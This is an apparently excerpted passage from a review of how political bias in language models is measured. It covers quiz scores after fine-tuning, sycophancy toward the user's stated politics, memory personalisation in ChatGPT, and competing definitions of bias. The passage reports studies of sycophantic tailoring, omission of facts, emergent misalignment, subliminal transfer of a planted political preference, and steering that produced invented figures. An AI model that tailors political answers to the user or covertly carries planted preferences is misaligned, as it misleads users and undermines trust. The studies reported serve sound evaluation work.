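| Falcon3 7B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

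Neutral text shifted the score in 26 of 32 cases and political text in 24. (The detailed results show shifts in only two of four cases for Falcon's social score after political training, which would make the second count 23.) Kamal and colleagues conclude that models' scores change regardless of what the training text is about. They argue that reading mathematical formulae would not change a person's politics. Because the models' scores did change, they doubt that the PCT and similar tests measure political bias at all.

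### Equal counts do not show that content is irrelevant

A count of significant shifts leaves out their size and direction. On 8 Values, maths problems and political questions both shifted Mistral's "tradition" score significantly, so both add one to the count. But they shifted it in opposite directions, by 16.9 and 10.3 percentage points. The sizes of some economic shifts on the PCT, in points, also differ a great deal:

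| Model and task | After neutral text | After political text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, summarisation | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3, question answering | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Mistral, classification | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma, classification | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Testing whether content matters requires comparing the two fine-tuned versions with each other. Kamal and colleagues report this comparison for 15 of the 16 pairs, and the social score differed significantly in 13. The number of significant shifts also depends on the cut-off. In a worked example, they use a stricter cut-off (p below 0.01) and call Gemma's shift after film reviews marginal, but they count it as significant in their table. With the stricter cut-off throughout, neutral text shifts Gemma's social score in one task instead of three, while political text still shifts it in three.

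The claim that content makes no difference is inconsistent with the paper's own figures. The political content may not have caused the differences, though, because the paired datasets also differ in length, tone and answer format. The argument against the quiz needs only the weaker claim that neutral text can move the score a long way. Mistral's 4.3-point shift after training on summaries of scientific papers supports that claim.

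### How many independent results there were

The eight sampling settings may not have produced eight separate results. For Falcon and Mistral on 8 Values, the F values for temperature and top-k are below 10⁻²⁷, so the average scores agreed almost to the last decimal place. Random sampling would rarely produce such close agreement. The program probably wasn't sampling, so each answer sheet would have entered the analysis four times, once for each combination of two temperatures and two top-k values. On the PCT, the agreement was close but not exact.

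Copying every result four times doesn't change the averages, but it makes F about four times too large. Dividing by four as a rough correction would lower Mistral's economic F from 221 to about 55, which is still very large, and its social F from 13.3 to about 3.3, below the usual significance threshold of about 3.9. The 13 differences between neutral and political training need the same correction, but most of them are probably large enough to remain significant.

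A more serious gap is that the team trained only one model on each dataset. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a "seed" fixes them. Suppose that five trainings on the same maths problems, with different seeds, shifted the economic score by +1.8, −1.2, +0.4, −0.9 and +0.6. The average shift is only +0.14, but anyone who trained once and tested that model 80 times could report a clear effect of maths. Kamal and colleagues did train three versions of each model on the scientific papers, with different seeds, and judged them equivalent, but they compared the quality of the summaries and not the PCT scores. Even the summaries varied for Falcon, whose overlap with the reference summaries was 0.20 with one seed and 0.48 and 0.46 with the others.

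The models were also small, and compression may matter more than the paper suggests. In a check on Llama 3.2 1B, training on film reviews shifted the compressed version's social score by 3.8 points in one direction and the uncompressed version's by 4.1 points in the other. Kamal and colleagues count this as support for their result because both shifts were significant. But one would also expect opposite shifts like these from a score that has little to do with politics, at least in a model this small.

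### Altered answering habits

Fine-tuning can change how a model answers a questionnaire without changing its politics. The discarded runs are direct evidence of this, because some models could no longer complete the quiz. A model that has just seen thousands of film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" may also have become more likely to choose one kind of label. If that made it agree more often, its social score would move towards authoritarian.

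A habit of agreeing can't explain the large shifts on the balanced economic items, but more random answering could, because it would pull a left-wing score towards zero. The paper doesn't state which score was subtracted from which, so readers can't tell from its table of differences whether Mistral moved towards the centre.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 32B on 99 examples naming a favourite team from the American South, and another on 98 naming teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become conservative and the second liberal, but the two gave similar ratings on most of nine political questions, and both differed from the original model. Both expressed more support for gun rights and for abortion. When asked to explain a rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, the Southern model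 sometimes defended the rating, sometimes replied that it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. Terry suggests that the models had learned to express opinions at all, or had become less coherent, either of which would change a questionnaire score.

### Narrow training can also change a model for real

Kamal and colleagues assume that neutral training doesn't change how a model behaves on political subjects. Research on emergent misalignment gives reason to doubt this. Models trained to write insecure code can begin to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappears when the training text presents the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about their writer, not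 just on the fact of training.

Fine-tuning on harmless text has side effects too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a Llama model trained on correct advice refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original, and a Qwen model with its reasoning switched off refused 31 points fewer. A model that refuses less may also take sides more readily, in a questionnaire and in ordinary conversation. The study therefore compares models trained on harmful text with models trained on harmless text, rather than with the original model.

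Text can carry a political preference that no reader would notice. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, told a model to love a particular politician and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. With Qwen2.5 7B and Donald Trump, the fresh copy named Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% after training on numbers from a model without that instruction. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

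The control is useful because training on ordinary number sequences did not produce a model that supported Trump. The team also trained with five seeds and checked whether the replies were still valid answers, which Kamal and colleagues did not do for the quiz. Hidden preferences of this kind probably don't explain the shifts after film reviews, because the teacher and student in this experiment were copies of one model. But training data evidently needs more than an absence of political words to count as neutral.

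### Deliberate political fine-tuning

Training a model towards a political side is easy. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes shifts after training on two to three dozen pairs of instructions and answers, and *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a two-stage method for training models towards five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. Lightweight fine-tuning is often enough to shift a model, so there is no reason to expect a stable score just because few parameters were altered. Kamal and colleagues do expect one for that reason.

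The most informative experiment, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, measured the same fine-tuned models in several ways. The team trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, written in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. It trained other versions on 100 music questions with answers favouring either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop. The table shows each model's PCT scores, how much closer its answers to Pew survey questions were to Democrats' answers than to Republicans', and its best-matching party in a German voting advice tool.

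| Training text | PCT economic | PCT social | Closer to Democrats by | German party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.4 | −8.1 | 0.047 | Greens |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.0 | −9.5 | 0.072 | Die Linke (left) |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.0 | −6.6 | 0.008 | Greens |
| The same, in a chat assistant's tone | +1.4 | −6.0 | −0.002 | FDP (free-market) |
| Balanced economics | −3.5 | −5.7 | 0.034 | Greens |
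| Music, country | +3.4 | +6.1 | −0.058 | AfD (far right) |
| Music, pop, indie and hip-hop | −9.6 | −8.8 | 0.076 | Die Linke |

Written answers moved in the same directions. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), answers on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment moved by −0.19 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and by +0.17 after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. This is good evidence that a questionnaire score can reflect a real change in a model.

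The size of the PCT shift did not reliably match the size of the shift on other measures. When the team rewrote the right-leaning answers in a chat assistant's tone, the shift in written answers became weaker, but the economic shift on the PCT more than doubled, from 4.4 points to 9.8. Training on balanced economics moved the PCT score further right than training on right-leaning economics did, but moved the Pew measure only a third as far. Some of the movement may also be shallow. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" in questions about physical directions 54% of the time, compared with 47% before training and 42% after training on left-leaning economics.

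A repeat on Gemma 3 12B poses a problem for both sides of the dispute. Training on accurate answers about food safety moved the written political answers to the right by 0.032, almost as far as right-leaning economics did (0.039), so neutral training can shift written answers too. Measured against the food-safety model instead of the original, right-leaning economics shifted the answers by only 0.007, and left-leaning economics by 0.119. The neutral training may have made the answers blander, since the original model scored 0.58 and both rightward shifts brought it closer to 0.5.

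Models also differ in how much training on values affects their answers to other kinds of questions. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), training on answers to a value survey carried over to moral judgements about everyday conflicts. The average gain in probability was 18.5% for Qwen3 8B, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.1% for Falcon3 7B. Falcon was also the model whose economic score did not change on average in the PCT experiment, but two results are too few to show that such training generally affects it less.

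### Political position inside the model

If a quiz and written answers can both pick up style, looking inside the model would help. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that predicts a property of the text from those numbers. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fitted probes to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of 32, the probe gave a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right only 64% of the time.

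The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and Tam pushed the activations along it while the model was writing. Pushing one way made the model describe public health insurance for all Americans as more equitable, while pushing the other way made it call the same policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attribute invented figures to a real Republican congressman. Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text, so it can't be the model's only representation of politics. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* also shifted political answers by altering a model's activations, and the shift held across languages and paraphrases.

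A second study shows how such a probe can mislead. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training. The chat model wrote balanced text throughout, but nearly all of its probe scores fell on the Republican side. About two thirds of that offset was a constant reflecting the average tweet. The largest contribution that varied with the model's activations came from a feature linked to numbered lists and formal language, which was more common in Republican tweets. A model fine-tuned to summarise scientific papers might well shift on this probe simply because it writes more formally.

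### An experiment that would settle the dispute

To tell whether a quiz score shifted because the test is bad or because the model changed, researchers can fine-tune the model on neutral text and track its quiz score, written answers and internal position together. No study described here has done all of this. The neutral datasets should include several formats, such as one-word labels and long answers, with at least five seeds each. A politically slanted dataset in the same format would show whether the three measures can detect a real change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of narrow training, pairs datasets in this way and reports each model's abilities, coherence and refusals, which would reveal whether a model has merely got worse.

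The quiz needs balanced arrangements of the options, and the written answers should come from ordinary requests that don't force the model to take a side. For the internal measure, researchers should fit a new probe to each version of the model, since Tam warns that a probe fitted to one version can't be read as showing partisanship in another. Researchers should also test each probe on texts that match in style but differ in politics. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training shifts activations in partly similar ways for training prompts and unrelated ones, so a political shift has to be distinguishable from this general change.

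| Quiz | Written answers | Internal position | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Stay | Stays | The quiz is measuring answering habits |
| Moves | Move the same way | Moves the same way | The model changed, and the quiz detected it |
| Moves | Move the same way | Stays | A change in style or in readiness to take sides, or a change the probe missed |
| Moves | Stay | Moves the same way | A political change that ordinary requests don't bring out, or a probe that reads style |

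Existing results suggest that the quiz often shows the direction of a deliberate change correctly but measures its size poorly. For small models after neutral training, the first row seems most likely, but the Gemma result on food safety means researchers can't assume it. Researchers can run the full comparison only on models whose internal numbers are public. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, outsiders can use only the quiz and the written answers.

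## Checking whether the answer depends on who asks and which product is used

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend partly on who interviews them. Chatbots similarly tend to adapt their answers to the views the user seems to hold, which is called sycophancy. A questionnaire prompt usually contains nothing about the user, so if a model's answers shift when the user mentions a party, a score from that one prompt describes only one kind of conversation. The score also may not describe the product people use, because most researchers test models through a programming interface, while the public mostly uses apps.

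### One sentence about the asker

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions fixed and varied only the asker's stated identity. In April 2026 they gave six models from five companies the PCT, 25 items from Pew's typology quiz and a large pool of Pew survey questions. They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, using six different openings.

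One of the six openings gave no information about the asker. Another read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and a third used the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" instead. The other three introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, a researcher at a progressive think tank, or a researcher at a conservative think tank. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

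For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel used the same distance measure as Santurkar and colleagues to determine whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

| Stated asker | Share of the 500 questions closer to Democrats, across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of the share with no stated asker |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
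| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative cue lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the PCT, it moved five of the six models to the right of centre. GPT-4o moved right too but stayed on the left. Three more runs and one at temperature zero gave nearly the same rightward shifts, so random sampling can't explain them.

### Why the leftward shift looks so small

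Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. They measured a leftward shift as a smaller distance from Democrats and a rightward shift as a smaller distance from Republicans. In the main run, each model gave one answer per question, and a single answer can't match a group whose members disagree.

Suppose Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5 across four ordered options, and Republicans split 5, 15, 30 and 50. A model that picks the second option is 0.25 away from the Democrats on the scale from 0 to 1. If a progressive cue moves it one place, to the first option, it is still 0.25 away, so the measured shift is zero. If a conservative cue instead moves it one place the other way, to the third option, its distance from the Republicans falls from 0.45 to 0.25, a shift of 0.20.

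The average leftward shift was 0.010 in the main run and disappeared when Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs. Dividing by a number so close to zero can produce almost any ratio. The shares in the table are a better guide, with shifts of 10–17 points to the left and 28–62 to the right. Even these have a ceiling, because a model that starts at 77% can gain at most 23 points but can lose 77.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling plays a part. They argue against another explanation, that the models hold fixed left-wing views and resist conservative cues. Their evidence is that the models that started further left also shifted further right under the conservative cue (r = 0.80). With only six models, however, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The correlation is also partly a result of arithmetic. If the cue brought every model to the same end point,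 the ones that started furthest left would have moved furthest, whatever the cause.

### Adapting to the asker or speaking for a group

The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is ambiguous because a model may treat it as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. If it does, the experiment mostly repeats the role-playing tests by Debevc and colleagues.

Törnberg and Schimmel concede that some of the shift is probably instruction-following, but they offer evidence that the models also adapt to the asker. For the 30 most divisive questions, they had each model name the option the asker wanted to hear before giving its own answer. With no stated asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11% of the time. They named the Democrats' option 87% of the time with the progressive cue and 19% with the conservative one.

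This shows that the models associate a bare survey question with a Democratic answer, but not that the association causes their own answers, since a model might name the option it was going to choose anyway. In 94% of their descriptions of the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. Yet the asker's average perceived ideology was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

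Replacing the presumed researcher with someone else is a more direct test. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to an academic, it should shrink considerably when a retiree asks. On the same 30 questions, the models' average distance from Democrats rose by 0.032 for a retiree and 0.035 for an "ordinary American", and fell by 0.008 for a student doing civics homework. For a conservative Republican, it rose by 0.47. So the lean mostly persists with ordinary askers, though GPT-5 moved more than average, by 0.14 for the "ordinary American".

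The think-tank openings are probably the best evidence of adaptation to the asker, because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation" doesn't sound like a request to speak for conservatives. They produced the same lopsided pattern with smaller shifts. Adaptation therefore seems real, but the experiment can't show how much of the 28–62 points is due to it.

### Party labels and opinions have different effects

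A user may mention a party, argue for a position, or do both. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effects of these two cues in 13 models. They used 450 short news events containing evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality rules were followed by more investment in renewable energy and higher costs for manufacturers.

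Each model commented on the event in up to 200 words. The prompt contained either the event alone, the event with a description of the user's political type, the event with a first-person opinion that revealed no identity, or all three. Three language models graded each comment on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Fu and colleagues subtracted each model's average shift under left-wing cues from its average shift under right-wing cues. A large positive difference means the model's comments move toward the user's politics.

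| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi followed the user's identity but moved against the user's stated opinion, so it would have appeared resistant to sycophancy in a test that used only opinions. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two columns was −0.76, meaning that models that responded strongly to one cue tended to respond weakly to the other.

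When both cues were present, the combined shift was close to the larger of the two separate shifts, not their sum. When the cues conflicted, identity sometimes had the larger effect. For example, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right when a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position.

Users may also find it harder to notice shifts caused by identity. The graders found that comments omitted one side's facts 9% of the time with no cue, 20% when the cue was an identity and 28% when it was an opinion.

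The identity effect in this experiment is probably larger than a passing remark about the user's politics would produce. The system prompt (the model's standing instructions) fully described the user's political group and said the analysis was for this user, which is close to instructing the model to tailor its answer. The grading is also a limitation, because the graders' average scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (r = 0.63) in a check of 100 responses.

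### What happened in real ChatGPT accounts

In ordinary use, a chatbot may have information about a user's politics that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. ChatGPT's memory feature stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Zannettou (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked.

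The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton University, used real accounts to test how ChatGPT's memory affects its answers. In the four days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension. The extension asked each user's own account every political question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news.

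Two graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

The researchers had to separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between repeated answers. For example, if two answers with memory score −1.5 and −1, and two without it score −0.5 and 0, the four gaps between an answer with memory and one without are 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 1, which average 1. Two answers given under the same setting differ by 0.5. Subtracting this variation from the average gap leaves 0.5 points as the effect of memory. With only one answer per setting, the researchers would have counted the ordinary variation as personalisation.

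The actual effect was much smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Only two of 576 voting-advice answers contained an outright recommendation, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

A small average change can hide a few large ones. In one published example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it. The researchers chose that example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur.

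Several features of the audit could have made the effect look smaller or larger than it is. With memory off, the model can often still see the user's name and approximate location, which would make the two settings more alike. But showing the graders all four answers at once may have made slight differences more noticeable. The participants were people willing to install an extension and share their answers. The researchers also warn that the numbers may change in the full report.

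The scale differs from the one Törnberg and Schimmel used, so the two effects can't be compared directly, but the average Princeton result shows no reversal like the one they found. Putting an explicit party label before a forced choice probably shows how far a model can shift rather than how far it usually does.

Creating artificial accounts with known memories is hard. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a small study of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) repeated political statements up to ten times, but ChatGPT stored none of them. Longer discussions did create memories for a liberal account, but 11 prompts supporting gun rights failed to create one for a conservative account. Once the accounts held political memories, the answers used different arguments and vocabulary. Anyone who repeats this needs to check what the memory contains before asking the test questions.

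### The same model behind a different product

An application programming interface (API) lets a researcher's program send text to a model and collect the reply. A consumer app usually adds a hidden system prompt and may add memory, web search and filters. It may also send some requests to a different version of the model.

Companies point to these differences when a test makes them look bad. In 2024, Proof News published a critical report, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, and Meta objected that the public would use its Meta AI product, not the developer model that Proof News had tested. OpenAI made a similar objection in October 2026 to a study by the research studio Convovo. Convovo had used APIs to make two models choose a candidate in nearly 500 midterm races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch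 story. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%.

The Princeton audit gives some support to OpenAI's objection, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in that audit. But Convovo also prompted the models not to hedge, so the product used may explain only part of the difference in results.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, isolated the effect of the product more carefully. They sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the apps and the closest matching APIs, within seconds of each other. They turned memory off and disabled web search where possible. Across nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy, API scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than app scores.

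The largest gap was in a sycophancy test, where each model judged a personal dispute and then a version with the roles reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer in both versions more often in the app than through the API, by 28.4 percentage points. None of the tests measured political slant, but a gap that large is a good reason to repeat political tests in the app.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding publicly circulated copies of the app's system prompts made the API's answers about as variable as the app's, but hardly changed the average absolute gap in accuracy (6.5 points before and 6.4 after). Changing the sampling settings didn't help either. They could not confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap.

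A fixed correction would not convert API scores into app scores, because the app score can be higher or lower. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. One version of Grok scored above 70 on both in November 2025. Three months later, it scored 75 through the API but almost zero on the web.

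APIs can change without notice too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the same API model name twice, two months apart, and found that the behaviour had completely reversed.

### The politics of the cited sources

When a model searches the web, its answer can favour one side through the publications it cites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations by 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in conversations with real users. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. Yang rated each outlet's leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans more often shared its links on Twitter. By this measure, the models of all three companies favoured left-leaning outlets, although they rarely cited unreliable ones.

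Dai, Cao and colleagues, in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, also found a consistent preference for left-leaning sources. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models tended to cite sources that were both left-leaning and highly rated for credibility. Citation counts alone can't separate a political preference from a preference for credible outlets, or from what the search engine happened to return.

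*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) removed the search engine's influence by using a fixed set of search results for each question. Six GPT and Claude models answered five questions about the 2026 midterms in an open-source test program. Each set of results contained three articles each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, plus one article that promoted a false or conspiratorial claim. Hagar scored the first three citations by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number cited, so −1 means all were left-leaning and +1 means all were right-leaning.

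Even with a balanced choice, all six models leaned left, with scores from −0.10 to −0.36. Hagar then added one sentence of memory about the user, without telling the models to use it.

| Memory | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Identifies as a Republican | +0.125 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | −0.035 (not statistically significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | +0.123 |

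The memory that the user was a Republican had the same effect as replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of the answers. As in the questionnaire experiment, the Republican cue had a larger effect than the Democratic one. The models' starting scores were between −0.10 and −0.36, which left plenty of room to move left before reaching −1, so Hagar's suggestion that they had less room to move in that direction is a weaker explanation here than for the questionnaire. Memories that the user was a college professor, an occupation that leans Democratic, or a real estate broker, one that leans Republican, had no clear effect.

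The memory about media distrust also made some models cite the misleading article more often. Claude Opus 5.5 cited it in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three GPT models never cited it. A model may cite an article to correct it, so a citation is not necessarily an endorsement.

The sources in a consumer app may also differ from those in Hagar's test program. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that the APIs for ChatGPT and Gemini did not reproduce the sources that users saw in the apps.

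### Choosing askers, accounts and products

A practical test can use eight versions of each request:

- no information about the asker
- an ordinary adult with no stated politics
- a supporter of each of the two main parties (two versions)
- a left-wing and a right-wing opinion with no party label (two versions)
- an irrelevant fact, such as Hagar's control sentence about a houseplant
- an explicit instruction to answer as a supporter of one party would.

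The party label should be a separate sentence, such as "I'm a Republican", so that it doesn't sound like an instruction to play a role. The last version shows how much the model's answers change when it is told to play one. With 50 requests and five repeats, this produces 2,000 answers per model and product. Countries with more than two large parties need more versions.

The main results should come from the product that people use. A new app account with memory off provides a baseline, and accounts whose stored political memories have been checked show what personalisation adds. Real users' accounts are the most realistic, but they are also the most expensive and raise privacy problems. The Princeton researchers let participants read every answer and hide personal details before sharing it. At least two answers to the same question are needed under each memory setting.

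Running the same requests through the API on the same day shows whether this cheaper method is good enough for later rounds. Testers should do one set of runs with web search on and another with it off, and record the cited sources. They should also record the date, the model's name and the type of subscription. Because products change without announcement, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) recommends repeating such tests regularly, for example every day or week.

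The results should include a separate score for each asker and product, because an average depends on who the users are. Suppose a model scores −0.4 when the user's politics are unknown, −0.5 for Democrats and +0.1 for Republicans, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If 40% of users reveal nothing and the rest split evenly between the parties, the average is −0.28. If Republicans make up 45% of users and Democrats 15%, it is −0.19, although the model hasn't changed. Another model could also average −0.28 by scoring −0.28 for every user, without adapting to them at all.

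## Deciding what will count as political bias

A separate score for each asker and product is useful only if the designer has decided what the score should measure. Anthropic, in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), concedes that political bias has no agreed definition and that a different measure might give quite different results. At least seven definitions are in use, and even a four-sentence answer can count as biased under some of them and not under others.

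### Seven definitions and what they assume

Studies based on quizzes usually treat bias as distance from the quiz's centre. *The Hidden Bias* (2025), for example, calls its models left-leaning because they fall in the left-libertarian quarter of the PCT map. This assumes that the quiz's arbitrary zero point is neutral. Santurkar and colleagues instead compared models with the public, which is a sensible test of bias if a fair model should hold opinions in the same proportions as the population. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has argued that either reference point is neutral.

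Bias can also mean closeness to one party. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) compares texts from six models with the positions of Swedish parties. The result depends on the parties' positions, because an answer can't look partisan on a subject where they all agree.

Anthropic defines bias as unequal treatment of opposing requests. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other counts as biased, whichever side it would choose if asked. The definition assumes that the two requests are true opposites and deserve equally good answers.

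Two further definitions rely on readers' judgments. In a 2025 study discussed by Stray and colleagues, Westwood and colleagues asked people whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans, and so defined bias as the slant readers perceived. Stray and colleagues ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer, and look for answers whose approval is as high as possible and about equal on both sides. They reason that neutrality is meant to keep a source trusted by people who disagree with each other. Their main version gives both sides equal weight regardless of their size, though they allow for other weightings.

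Finally, an answer can be biased because it departs from the evidence. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models on political facts with direct questions and with loaded questions that presuppose something false. In one example, a Llama model went along with the false belief instead of correcting it. This definition requires agreed evidence, and it can't settle what people ought to value.

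OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) combines several of these ideas in a list of five behaviours that count as bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Under this list, an answer can be biased even if every fact in it is correct.

### One answer about a carbon tax

Suppose a user asks whether the country should have a carbon tax, and a model replies:

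> Burning fossil fuels is warming the planet. A carbon tax reduces emissions by making those fuels more expensive. The tax takes a larger share of income from poorer households unless the government returns the money. The country should adopt a carbon tax and pay the revenue back to households.

In this invented country, 55% of people support a carbon tax and 45% oppose it. The left-wing party is for the tax, the right-wing party is against it, and the local political quiz counts support as a left-wing answer.

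Three alternative replies show where the definitions differ. The first leaves the choice open by replacing the last sentence with "Whether that is worth it depends on how you weigh future climate damage against higher prices now." The second makes the same change and opens with "Scientists disagree about whether burning fossil fuels is warming the planet." The third is a plain refusal. All the figures in the table are invented.

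| Definition | Recommends the tax | Leaves the choice open | Leaves it open and doubts the warming | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the quiz's centre | Left | No score | No score | No score |
| Distance from the public (0 to 1) | 0.45 | No score | No score | No score |
| Closest party | Left-wing | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Treatment of opposing requests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
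| Readers who see a left / right slant | 60% / 5% | 25% / 10% | 12% / 12% | 5% / 5% |
| Average approval, supporters / opponents of the tax | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Errors of fact | None | None | One | None |

The distance from the public is 0.45 if the model recommends the tax every time. If it recommended the tax in 55 of 100 runs and opposed it in the other 45, the distance would be zero, although every user would get a one-sided answer. The row on opposing requests is empty because a tester would need two answers, one making the case for the tax and one making the case against it. The model could pass that test by writing two equally persuasive one-sided essays.

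Readers see no slant in the refusal, but both sides like it less than any other reply. The conflict is worst for the reply that doubts the warming, which is the only one that contains a false statement. Readers see no overall slant in it either, and its approval is the best balanced of the four, because both sides approve of it equally and any reply that one side likes more, the other likes less.

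### Balance against accuracy

Stray and colleagues reduce this problem by testing only questions of value. They ask whether people favour carbon taxes, which depends partly on how people weigh costs and benefits. They don't ask whether the climate is changing, which evidence can settle. Answers to value questions usually still contain factual claims, as the replies about the carbon tax do, so a designer has to check the facts in each answer separately from its balance.

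The right behaviour also depends on the kind of request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a scheme that treats writing a one-sided argument as neutral if the user asked for one, and refusing to write it as a failure. Under this scheme, the model should correct false premises in questions without overcorrecting. If the user asks what ought to be done, it should present the competing positions without steering. Treating weakly and strongly supported claims as equals also counts as a fault. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the two online encyclopedias, adapts a similar standard from Wikipedia. Articles should cover significant views in proportion, separate facts from opinions and avoid exaggerating fringe views.

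Equal treatment of opposing requests can conflict with accuracy too. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence. That is reasonable for essays on whether a carbon tax is good policy, but for essays on whether vaccines cause autism, a model could match the strength of the evidence only by making some up or leaving some out. OpenAI avoids this by penalising one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", though someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

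### Reward models trained on true statements

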